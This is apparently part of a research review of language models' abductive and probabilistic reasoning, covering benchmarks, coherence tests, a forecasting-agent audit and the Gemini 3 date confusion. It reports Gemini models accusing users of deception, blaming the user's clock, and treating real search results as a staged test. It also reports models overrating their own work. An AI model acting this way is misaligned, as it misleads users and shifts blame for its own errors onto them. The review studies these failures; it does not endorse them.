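With one hidden statement and a tree of height 1, every model was more than 80% accurate. With several hidden statements, accuracy fell from above 80% at height 1 to below 50% at height 2 for every model except GPT-4o. The number of hidden statements explains little of this drop, because a model with an 80% chance of finding three independent statements should have about a 77% chance of finding 3.5. At height 4, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but very few answers were the simplest ones. Common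 mistakes included reversing a rule (all mammals are cats), adding unnecessary hypotheses, and repeating an observation as its own explanation.

Eight solved examples of the same difficulty raised strong accuracy and quality on the taller trees, while eight easy examples made no significant difference. The current version of the paper also covers OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, which did better than Llama 3 70B on all three scores. Both models explained nearly all the observations on the shorter trees but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often. Sun and Saparov present this as evidence about reward training, but the models compared differ in many other ways. The only training they did was supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, which improved strong accuracy by 11% at height 1 and 1.5% at height 4.

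The test measures economy, and a more economical answer isn't always more probable. If all dalpists are rainy, then rompuses, sarpers and Jerry must be rainy too, so by the conjunction rule the general statement can't be more probable than the three narrower ones together. Sun and Saparov offer a Bayesian argument for their quality score, but it assumes that theories with fewer assumptions are more probable. This is more plausible if the theories are rival accounts of which rules produced the facts, since only one such account can be right.

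The paper's sample prompts also call for hypotheses that explain all the observations, but not for as few as possible, so some of the extra hypotheses may reflect the instructions. Three human judges agreed with the quality score on 79% of 100 questions, but they had been told to prefer concise explanations. Poor performance on this test doesn't show that a model gives simple explanations too little probability, because the test doesn't collect probabilities from the model.

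### Choosing between explanations

Choosing between two explanations is easier to test. In the widely used ART problems, a model reads two observations and picks the event that better connects them. For example, if someone leaves a window open and later finds papers all over the floor, the options might be a gust of wind and a phone call. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used ART problems to compare reasoning models with 120 people.

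*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) combines 27 sets of problems and scores models separately on writing explanations and selecting them. When Qwen-3.5-27B reasoned step by step on ART, it selected the right explanation 92% of the time. When it had to write an explanation, a second language model judged that it matched the reference answer only 53% of the time. This gap overstates the difference between the two abilities, because guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time, and a written explanation can be plausible without matching the reference. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest models in the study, selected the right ART explanation 88% and 94% of the time without written reasoning. Written reasoning improved results when a model had to link several pieces of evidence, but often worsened them when it had to come up with an explanation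 freely.

In another of the benchmark's tasks, the model reads four to six batches of facts about a cyberattack and names the likely attacker after each batch. Salimi and colleagues found that models rarely changed their first answer. That answer may have been right, but each model could also see its earlier answers, and the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this alone makes a model more likely to repeat them.

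Conjunction problems, such as the one about Linda the bank teller, also usually test which option a model chooses. According to *CogBias* (2026), a 2024 study found that GPT-4 committed the conjunction fallacy about as often as people do. Newer models may do better on the original problem only because it appears in their training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested TypeSafe's Jev model, which returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original problem, giving the correct option an average probability of about 90%. In an edited version, it chose incorrectly in all 500 runs and gave the correct option an average probability of less than 3%. The same rule solves both problems, so Jev was probably not applying it to either.

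Familiarity with a problem can also hurt a model's reasoning. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed the Linda problem to state that she is active in the feminist movement, and asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist activist. The right answer is now the activist, because the problem states that she is one. The paper presents OpenAI o1's solution as an example of faulty reasoning.

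*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) found a similar pattern across a wider range of probability problems. Eight models averaged 96% on standard exercises but 59% on problems with counterintuitive answers. Performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised well-known problems, and by up to 34% when the prompt contained a misleading suggestion. These problems have exact answers, so they test calculation more than judgment. Still, the results show that success on a famous puzzle is weak evidence of how a model will handle an unfamiliar one.

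### Choosing correctly and weighing badly

Bayes' rule requires one to consider how common each cause is. Suppose 1% of pumps have a cracked impeller, and a test flags 90% of cracked impellers and 10% of sound ones. The probability that a flagged pump has a crack is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8%

Someone who answers 90% has ignored how rare cracks are, an error called base-rate neglect. The 2024 study of GPT-4 also found this error at roughly human rates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports more than 5,000 trials with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models came close to human performance on a problem of this type, though their reasoning was more rigid and rule-based. People often neglect base rates, so human performance is not a high standard. Both models are also now well behind the leading ones.

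*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a task in which models had to identify a protein from experimental results. Without extended reasoning, recent models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while weaker models did no better than guessing.

The paper measures such errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra logarithmic loss one should expect from using the wrong probabilities. If the correct probabilities of two explanations are 0.7 and 0.3 and a model states 0.95 and 0.05, it has chosen correctly, but its divergence is

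0.7 × ln(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.32

A perfect set of probabilities has a divergence of zero. In a version of the game Twenty Questions, turning on extended reasoning greatly reduced the divergence for all three models tested. Modern reasoning models had a divergence close to zero no matter how many pieces of evidence they had to combine. So when a problem contains the information needed for an exact answer, the main difficulty for these models seems to be calculating it without writing out the steps.

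### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven leading models give consistent probabilities when an event depends on a hidden cause. Its motivation was Scientist AI, a proposal from the AI safety organization LawZero for a system that would estimate the probabilities of statements and explanations rather than pursue goals. Such a system could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two answers should agree.

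They agree if the system obeys the law of total probability. If exactly one of several hidden causes is at work, then

P(event) = sum of P(cause) × P(event given that cause) over all causes

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. With three possible causes, that takes seven questions: one about the event, three about the causes, and three about the event given each cause.

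In one problem, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt gives the sources' track records and explains that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55% of the time. The hidden cause is whether one source, the Gazette, is careful. From the information given, the probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore

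0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Suppose a model gets all the parts right but answers 0.35 when asked directly about the plant. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

ln(0.35/0.65) − ln(0.307/0.693) = −0.619 + 0.814 = 0.195

A gap of 0.1 near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points. On this scale, the difference between 1% and 2% is about as large as the difference between 33% and 50%.

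Other problems concerned machines with three possible faults, or claims with several parts that could each be true or false. Some prompts stated every probability, and others used words such as "usually". The true answer to every question could be computed from the numbers used to generate the problem. The table shows the results in log-odds.

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Lasting inconsistency | Average error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
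|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own sums by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. Every model was nearly consistent on the fault and news-source problems that stated all the probabilities. The gaps were largest for claims with several parts and evidence described only in words, averaging 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

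### Rewording noise and lasting inconsistency

A model could have a large gap because its answers change with the wording of the question, or because its judgments conflict under any wording. To tell these apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Gaps of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 on one problem average to zero and look like noise, whereas three gaps of +0.3 show an inconsistency that asking again will not remove.

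GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but more of GLM's came from rewording, so averaging several answers would help GLM more. DeepSeek was almost exactly consistent on most problems but repeatedly wrong on a few. Its lasting inconsistency is larger than its average gap because the lasting inconsistency column squares the gaps before averaging, which gives large ones more weight. Lasting inconsistency was clearly above zero for DeepSeek, Gemini, Haiku and, at a much lower level, GPT-6.1 Sol. Each estimate is based on only 83 checks, so the true value for Opus could be as high as 0.14 even though its estimate is 0.00.

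Inconsistent answers were also less accurate. Within each model, the size of the gap correlated with the error in the direct answer (0.40 to 0.62). Answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers with a gap below 0.1. Part of this is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one must be wrong. The check is still useful because it doesn't require knowing the true answer, but it doesn't show which estimate is more accurate. When the answers conflicted badly, the sum over causes was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

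Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent model, had an average error of 0.34. The error in the probabilities of the hidden causes is the most relevant measure of how well models weigh explanations. Averaged over all seven models, it was 0.13 when the prompt gave every probability as a number and 0.69 when it used words. An error of 0.69 is, for example, the difference between 50% and 67%. Some of that error comes from translating words into numbers, since a word like "usually" doesn't specify an exact frequency.

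In Potash's test, longer reasoning did not make the answers more consistent. The two most consistent models reasoned the least, and when a rewording led a model to reason for longer, its gap was neither larger nor smaller. This is compatible with the benefit of reasoning found in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, which compared reasoning with none at all, because all of the models in Potash's test used some reasoning.

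In some ways, the test was easier than explaining a real event. The prompts listed the possible causes and indicated how common each one was, in numbers or in words. Someone who asks a model why a company's sales fell usually has neither a complete list of possible causes nor a reliable idea of how often each one occurs.

### Are the errors like human ones?

An earlier study found that models' inconsistencies closely resembled those of people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy, cold, both, or either. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

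P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

For both people and models, sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were close to zero, those with one more plus term than minus terms were positive, and those with two more were further above zero. Larger models had smaller deviations, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation is that every judgment is pulled toward 50%. In a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian sampler, a person imagines N cases, counts how many fit, and combines the count with a prior belief that favors middling probabilities. If the prior has strength β and the underlying probability is θ, the average judgment is

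(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this equals 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the second sum above changes from 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 to 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. The same pull would make the probabilities of three mutually exclusive explanations add up to 1.1 when someone judges them separately.

Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that something similar happens in language models because predicting text resembles Bayesian inference about the process that produced it. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts each judgment, predicts the same overall pattern. A model that always answered 50% would also produce this pattern, though the models' answers did vary.

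Newer results don't show models erring in a common direction. In Potash's problems with several-part claims, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the sums over causes, as one would expect if it overestimated the probability of combined statements, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Potash takes this as a sign that the inconsistencies come from each model's training rather than from a shared rule of thumb.

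Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, also found opposite errors in two models when they asked separately about each of three mutually exclusive labels, such as whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The three probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average, which resembles the human pattern that support theory describes. With extended reasoning turned off, Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for "yes" added up to 0.71.

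Qwen's errors depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. When they used its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it stated its probabilities in writing, it rejected both in 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. Both models gave "either B or C" slightly less probability than "not A", whereas people tend to give a list of alternatives more probability than a general description of the same possibilities.

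A user can avoid totals above or below 1 by asking about all the options in one question and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. However, Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all their checks by always giving each of the three labels a probability of one-third, even though those answers would be uninformative.

GPT-5 was more coherent than people in a direct comparison. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked it to take on the profiles of 553 people and judge the chances of Biden and Trump in various states in the 2020 election. The people had made the same judgments shortly before the vote. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%. It sometimes committed the conjunction fallacy by rating two results together as more probable than the less likely one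 alone, but unlike some of the people, it never rated the combination above both. GPT-5's training data almost certainly included the election results, so its coherence may not carry over to events whose outcome it has not learned.

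## Why do models sometimes give the simpler explanation too little probability?

A literature search found no study that directly measures whether models give the simpler explanation too little probability, so it is not certain that they do. Such a study would collect many events with known causes, have a model divide its probability between a simple explanation and a more elaborate one for each event, and check how often the simple explanation was right when the model gave it, say, 30%. The available evidence is experiments on related abilities, an audit of one model's worst forecasts, and reports of a chatbot that disputed the current date.

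### Related experiments

The closest study, by Sun and Saparov, tested whether models find the simplest explanation but did not measure how much probability they give it.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) found that GPT-4 favored the simpler of two rules. Each prompt contained example strings of zeros and ones with their outputs, and both rules fit all the examples. The simple rule copied the first digit, while the complex rule gave the more common value among three other digits. GPT-4 then had to give the output for a new string on which the rules disagreed. Over 50 such prompts, its most probable answers followed the simple rule. When the examples fit only the complex rule, its answers agreed more with the complex rule. GPT-4 is an old model and the task is artificial, but a general bias against simplicity should have appeared here too.

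Models may also give some simple explanations too little probability because they miss coincidences that favor them. Suppose four numbers drawn at random from a hidden set of numbers up to 100 are 2, 8, 16 and 64. The set could be the even numbers or the powers of two. There are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two (not counting 1), so if repeats are allowed, these draws are (50/6)^4, or about 4,800, times as probable if the set is the powers of two. People tend to notice such coincidences. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) found no strong evidence that five language models did so without help. The models did better when they had explicit access to the possible hypotheses.

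A model with this weakness would give too little probability to explanations that make sharp predictions. Simple explanations often make such predictions, but not always. "Even numbers" is arguably the simpler description here, but it makes the vaguer prediction.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The most discussed examples come from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. The agents could search only a frozen collection of web pages, so they could not look up the outcomes. Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6.

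In May 2026, Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, described four of these forecasts.

| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.3 million people vote in New York City's mayoral election | 25% | More than 2 million voted |
| The Argentine peso loses at least 8% by the end of the year | 85% | It lost about 5% |
| The UN Security Council adopts a ceasefire resolution by December 31, without a US veto | 8% | It did so on November 17 |
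| The US or Venezuela confirms direct contact between their governments by December 31 | 10% | Trump called Maduro on November 21 |

For the New York election, the agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters. It multiplied the two to get 1.34 million, which is above the threshold. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the probability of turnout exceeding the threshold at 25%. Schwarz concludes that the agent backed away from an answer it had correctly worked out.

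The calculation supported a probability above 25%, though not a very high one. Turnout would pass 1.3 million if the ratio was above 1.18, only slightly below its historical value. If we assume for illustration that the ratio typically varies by 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of passing 1.3 million is roughly 58% to 65%. The agent was right that the ratio was unstable, since it turned out to be more than 1.8. But the agent mistakenly treated this instability as a reason for a low probability, even though the ratio could also have come out higher than usual.

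The other three cases fit the pattern less well. In the peso forecast, the agent wrote seven sourced paragraphs supporting a large fall and one bullet point on the actual outcome, in which President Milei's party won the midterm election and the peso rallied. The analysis was lopsided, but the neglected outcome was not obviously the simpler one, because it required both an election victory and a rally. In the UN and Venezuela forecasts, the agent identified how the event could happen but gave it a low probability. The simplest forecast in both cases was that nothing would change, so the agent erred by being too cautious about predicting change rather than by underrating the simpler forecast.

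One type of error that the experts found is closer to giving the simpler explanation too little probability. The agent sometimes showed why the most extreme version of an outcome was unlikely, and then also lowered the probability of a milder version. For example, reasons to doubt that a border clash will become a full war are not reasons to doubt that the clash will happen. The broader claim makes fewer assumptions, but the agent lowers its probability because of an objection that applies only to the narrower one. In another type of error, the agent made an excellent forecast and then went back to a more cautious starting estimate, as in the New York case. Liptay and colleagues don't say how often each type occurred.

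The audit can't show how common any of these errors are, because its 130 forecasts were chosen for doing badly. About half were the least accurate of all, and the rest did worst compared with FutureSearch's own, more accurate agent. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance will happen, and those forecasts will be among its worst. The comparison with a better agent was meant to find avoidable errors, but Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that this agent may be overfitted to these questions. The experts found serious errors in only 24 of the 130 cases.

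Over all the questions, the Opus agent was well calibrated. The reliability term of its Brier score was 0.005, which means its probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 7 percentage points. Liptay and colleagues also describe a "sag" in the leading agents' calibration curves. If this means that the curves lay below the line of perfect calibration, events happened less often than the agents predicted, which is the opposite of what the New York, UN and Venezuela cases suggest.

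FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because its forecasting service uses the agent that outperformed Opus. The company has published the questions, the outcomes and that agent's reasoning, so outsiders can check part of the work. Anthropic has since released newer Opus models, which the audit does not cover.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model did not accept that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes Karpathy's post about the exchange and reports that the model suggested he was deliberately misleading it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet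 access at first, and that it accepted the date and apologized once it could look things up. All three articles describe the same test, so they count as one observation.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, so most of that year was missing from its training data. The ordinary explanation for an unfamiliar date was that time had passed since the cutoff.

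Search results did not always remove the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a forum post from February, quotes the reasoning Gemini 3 Pro displayed before answering. When the user asked who leads the US Department of War, the model wrote that news from 2026 looked like satire or an alternate reality, then gave the right answer. While reasoning about another question, it concluded that its search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it. The user found its final answers nearly always reasonable. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 correctly said which year came next, while ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it wrong at first.

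The reports are credible evidence that Gemini 3 sometimes favored an odd explanation over an ordinary one, but they contain no probabilities and don't show how often this happened. "This is a test" is also a short explanation, but it is weak because it fits any evidence, just as the coin of unknown bias could produce any number of heads. The suspicion had some basis, because developers do test models with invented scenarios. One reader of the forum post suggested that Google had trained the model to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the text a model reads, and that this training made it suspicious of strange claims.

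### Seven possible causes

The table lists seven reasons why a model might underrate a simple explanation. "Measured" means an experiment has shown the effect in language models on some task, "inferred" means the effect would follow from measurements of something closely related, and "conjectured" means the claim rests on arguments or isolated cases. Even the measured effects come from tasks in which models did not have to weigh a simple explanation against an elaborate one.

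| Possible cause | What it predicts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Details make an account seem plausible | Adding a detail raises an account's probability | Measured, but rare in several models |
| The elaborate account gets more text | Writing more about the simple account raises its probability, even with no new evidence | Conjectured |
| The options leave out error, chance or "something else" | The probabilities depend on how someone lists the options | Measured for labels, inferred for explanations |
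| The model has already written one account | Whichever account came first gains | Measured for answers, inferred for explanations |
| The model avoids extreme numbers | Very likely accounts get too little probability and very unlikely ones too much | Measured, with conflicting results |
| The model is reluctant to report its own mistake | "I made an error" gets less probability than "another model made an error" | Inferred |
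| Training text contains too many remarkable causes | Base models have the same bias | Conjectured |

### Detail and length

Jev made the conjunction error in every run of the edited problem in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*. But *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 50 conjunction problems to five other models, including Opus 4.6, and found the error in only 0% to 10% of cases. On 96 items where increasingly strong evidence should have steadily raised or lowered the probability, the same five models moved it the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. Potash also found that models leaned in different directions on claims with several parts, so a preference for detail is unlikely to explain a bias that all models share.

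Related words can raise the probability a model gives a sentence, even when the sentence describes an impossible event. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared sentences about unlikely events, such as a delinquent giving a car a parking ticket, with sentences about impossible ones. When the impossible sentence used a word related to the context, such as "brake" in a sentence about a car, every model tested gave it a higher probability than the unlikely sentence at least half the time. Because these were probabilities of sentences, a model might still answer that the event is impossible if asked whether it could happen.

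*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that training rewards explanations that people find compelling over those that are likely to be true. It borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant, unifying and simple, and "likely" ones. If this argument is right, models should give simple explanations too much probability rather than too little.

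The peso forecast suggests that the amount of text an agent writes about an outcome might also affect the probability it assigns. The agent wrote far more about the fall than about the alternative, but it may have done so because it already expected the fall. In the New York case, the agent wrote out the full calculation and still gave the result little weight.

Cho and Koshiyama found that adding one favorable sentence raised probability estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while adding an unfavorable one lowered them by 7 to 10. But the sentences contained new evidence, such as a company founder's ten years of industry experience. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to describe the same facts in more words.

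### Missing options and split accounts

A user who asks whether sales fell because of a rival's campaign or a change in the weather has left out the possibility that someone added up the figures wrongly. If the model divides all its probability between the two listed causes, it gives the simplest explanation none. Many tests of abduction have the same limitation because they have a model choose from a fixed list of hypotheses, as *Wiring the 'Why'* describes.

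Adding an option for "none of these" may not be enough. Kadavath and colleagues found that a base model chose it too rarely, and later models have had similar trouble. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a rule and an observation, and asked which hypothesis would explain the observation. If the rule is "all B are C" and the observation is "A is B", the right answer is "neither", because the rule doesn't explain why A is B. Models often failed on problems of this kind, and in the paper's reported results for this form, they always picked "A is C", which follows from the observation but doesn't explain it.

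How a user divides up the elaborate explanation can also change the result. Suppose a warehouse's records list 900 boxes, but a count finds only 90. The simple explanation is that someone typed an extra zero. The elaborate explanation is that a thief took 810 boxes with one employee's help. A model gives the typing error a probability of 40% and the theft 60%. The user then splits the theft into three versions, in which the helper was a driver, a guard or a manager.

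| Explanation | Before the split (%) | Coherent split (%) | Incoherent split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Theft with a driver's help | – | 20 | 30 |
| Theft with a guard's help | – | 20 | 30 |
| Theft with a manager's help | – | 20 | 30 |
| All versions of the theft | 60 | 60 | 90 |

If these are the only possible helpers, the probabilities of the three versions should add up to 60%. But each version sounds plausible, and in the last column the model gives each one 30%. That leaves 10% for the typing error, although the model has no new information about the warehouse.

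The size of the drop depends on how the model arrives at its final numbers. If it also judged the typing error separately and again gave it 40%, the four probabilities would total 130%. Scaling them down to 100% would leave the typing error with 40/130, or 31%.

Support theory predicts this effect in people, and Li and colleagues measured something similar in two models. Jev gave "B or C" 0.137 less probability than the sum of what it gave B and C separately, and Qwen3.8-27B gave it 0.041 less. A discrepancy as large as Jev's would lower the probability of the typing error from 40% to about 26%. Jev's average error in the total was also smaller with two hypotheses (0.064) than with three (0.141). *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) reports the same kind of discrepancy in models that answer questions about images.

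These experiments used fixed labels and answer options, not explanations of events, so applying their results to the warehouse is an inference. Splitting the typing error into an extra zero, a misread form and a wrong product code would help the simple account in the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on simplicity itself. Elaborate accounts may benefit more often, because they contain more details that can vary and so are easier to split into versions.

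### Earlier accounts and the model's own mistakes

The choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues measured could make a model stick to an elaborate account it has already written. The bias should favor a simple account just as much if the model writes that one first. Researchers could test this by reversing the order in which the model writes the two accounts.

The Opus agent could abandon a conclusion it had written, as it did when forecasting whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a nationwide strike beginning on or after October 15, 2025, and lasting at least a week. The agent first concluded that a strike already under way had settled the question. Two steps later, it corrected this because that strike had begun on October 13. But it then gave a new strike a 72% chance, mainly because the union had announced a series of escalating steps. Its final analysis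 left out the union president's statement that members would meet before deciding on an indefinite strike. The union suspended its action and later signed an agreement with the government. A second run gave 75%, so the error was not limited to one run.

Sometimes the simplest explanation is that the model made a mistake. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, and a similar tendency could lead them to underestimate how likely they are to have made an error. The forum post *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies* proposes another reason but does not test it. Nearly all the text a model learns from comes from people with good eyesight and a continuous memory, so the model may respond as if it has these abilities too. It would then stick to its description of an image when the simpler explanation is that it misread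 the image.

In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own earlier attempt and predicted its score on hidden test cases. The predictions were too high, even though the models were told that the hidden cases differed from those used during development and were asked for the main risk. Where the cases differed by design, the models predicted only 27% of the actual drop in score. For example, if the score fell from 80 to 40, that would mean a prediction of about 69. In tasks where the provided cases came with their answers, the models predicted 55% of the drop.

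These predictions show overconfidence about finished work, but they don't show that a model judges its own work more leniently. Showing that would require another model to make less optimistic predictions from the same logs.

*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's report from April 2025, describes how Gemini 2.5 responded to dates from 2025 by writing that the clock on the user's computer was probably wrong. That is an ordinary explanation, but it places the mistake with the user rather than the model. When the user questioned it, the model apologized at once, then described April 3, 2025, as about a year away. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected their mistakes about the next year within the same reply, without prompting. Models therefore admit some errors, especially when a user objects, but they may still give their own errors too little probability when nobody has suggested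 one.

### Cautious numbers

A model that avoids extreme numbers would underrate a simple explanation only if that explanation was very likely. It might say 80% when the evidence supports 95%, but the same habit would raise its estimate when the evidence supports 5%. Avoiding extremes also can't explain why a model would move from above 50% to 25%, as the Opus agent appears to have done in the New York case. That agent also gave forecasts of 8%, 10% and 85%, so it was not especially reluctant to give extreme numbers.

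The evidence for this habit is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with prediction markets, where the price of a bet reflects how likely traders think an event is. The models usually gave lower probabilities than the market, even though their prompts included market data, and they rarely matched prices close to certainty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely. But the comparison included only outcomes that came true, so it can't show whether the models pull their estimates toward 50% or give every outcome too little probability.

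One can test for excessive caution by moving forecasts away from 50% and checking whether they improve. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a correction of this kind, called Platt scaling, raised its system's accuracy to the level of expert human forecasters. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed version, which multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by √3, changing 70% to 81% and 90% to 98%. This made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154. Both systems had first averaged several forecasts, which can itself pull numbers toward 50%, so an improvement from the correction would not prove that the original forecasts were too cautious.

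A different kind of caution would be to doubt whatever the question proposes. Cho and Koshiyama's main test bears on this, although they designed it to measure optimism. They asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. Their score is

P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

They call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. But the right-hand side treats success and failure alike, so the score only shows whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than 100%. In the paper's example, a model gives a company a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. This would get a pessimistic score of −15, though most people would call the model optimistic.

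Fourteen of the models scored above zero, and Opus 4.6 scored −5.1. On average, Opus put the probability of the outcome named in the question about 2.5 points too low for the probabilities of the two opposing outcomes to add up to 100%. That fits the direction of three of the four forecasts Schwarz described, but it is much too small to explain them.

Schwarz suggests that training meant to prevent overconfidence may have made the model too cautious. Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training lowered the totals they measured in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised them in all four pairs of Llama models. But their comparison doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible, and it didn't include Claude models.

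### Remarkable causes in training text

News reports and novels tend to dwell on unusual events. A newspaper is more likely to report a theft from a warehouse than a typing error in the warehouse's records. A model that learns from such texts could overestimate how often remarkable causes occur, much as models have described bananas as green. This is a conjecture, because training text also includes manuals and medical textbooks that discuss ordinary causes at length, and the overall balance is hard to judge.

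The confusion about dates may be a special case. Any text written before January 2025 that describes 2026 as the present is fiction, prediction or error. It would be reasonable for a model trained only on text from before that date to treat a 2026 news story as invented, unless later training taught it that people would use it long after its data ended. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example when the prompt states that crabs have never existed.

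The altered Linda problem in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* likewise suggests that familiar text can keep a model from using the facts in its prompt. However, the familiar answer to the Linda problem is that she is a bank teller, so the example doesn't show a preference for remarkable stories.

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions could help test the conjecture. If the bias comes from the training text, base models should have it too. The bias should also be weaker for subjects such as arithmetic errors in spreadsheets, where an unusual cause makes a less appealing story.

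### When the simple explanation deserves a low probability

A low probability for the simple explanation may be correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states that its authors know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. This is a fair objection when neither explanation contains the other, but it goes too far when one explanation is the other plus extra claims, because the conjunction rule then makes the simpler one at least as probable.

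How much weight simplicity deserves also depends on the subject. *It's all in your head* (2026) repeats the warning that Occam's razor is useful in physics but can be dangerous in biology. Living things evolved by adding to and reusing what was already there, so the mechanism behind a symptom may be more complicated than it needs to be. Even in physics, simplicity depends on how something is described. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another.

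Researchers can show that a model is biased against simple explanations only if they know how often those explanations are right. In the warehouse example, the drop from 40% to 10% proves only that the model's answers were inconsistent. If past investigations found that typing errors caused 10% of such shortages, the model's first answer of 40% was too high.

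## What makes a model's probabilities more accurate?

Developers can train a model to state more accurate probabilities, while everyone else has to correct the numbers afterward or ask for them differently. Most tests of these methods use questions with known answers, so we know less about how much they help with explanations of events.

### Training on examples

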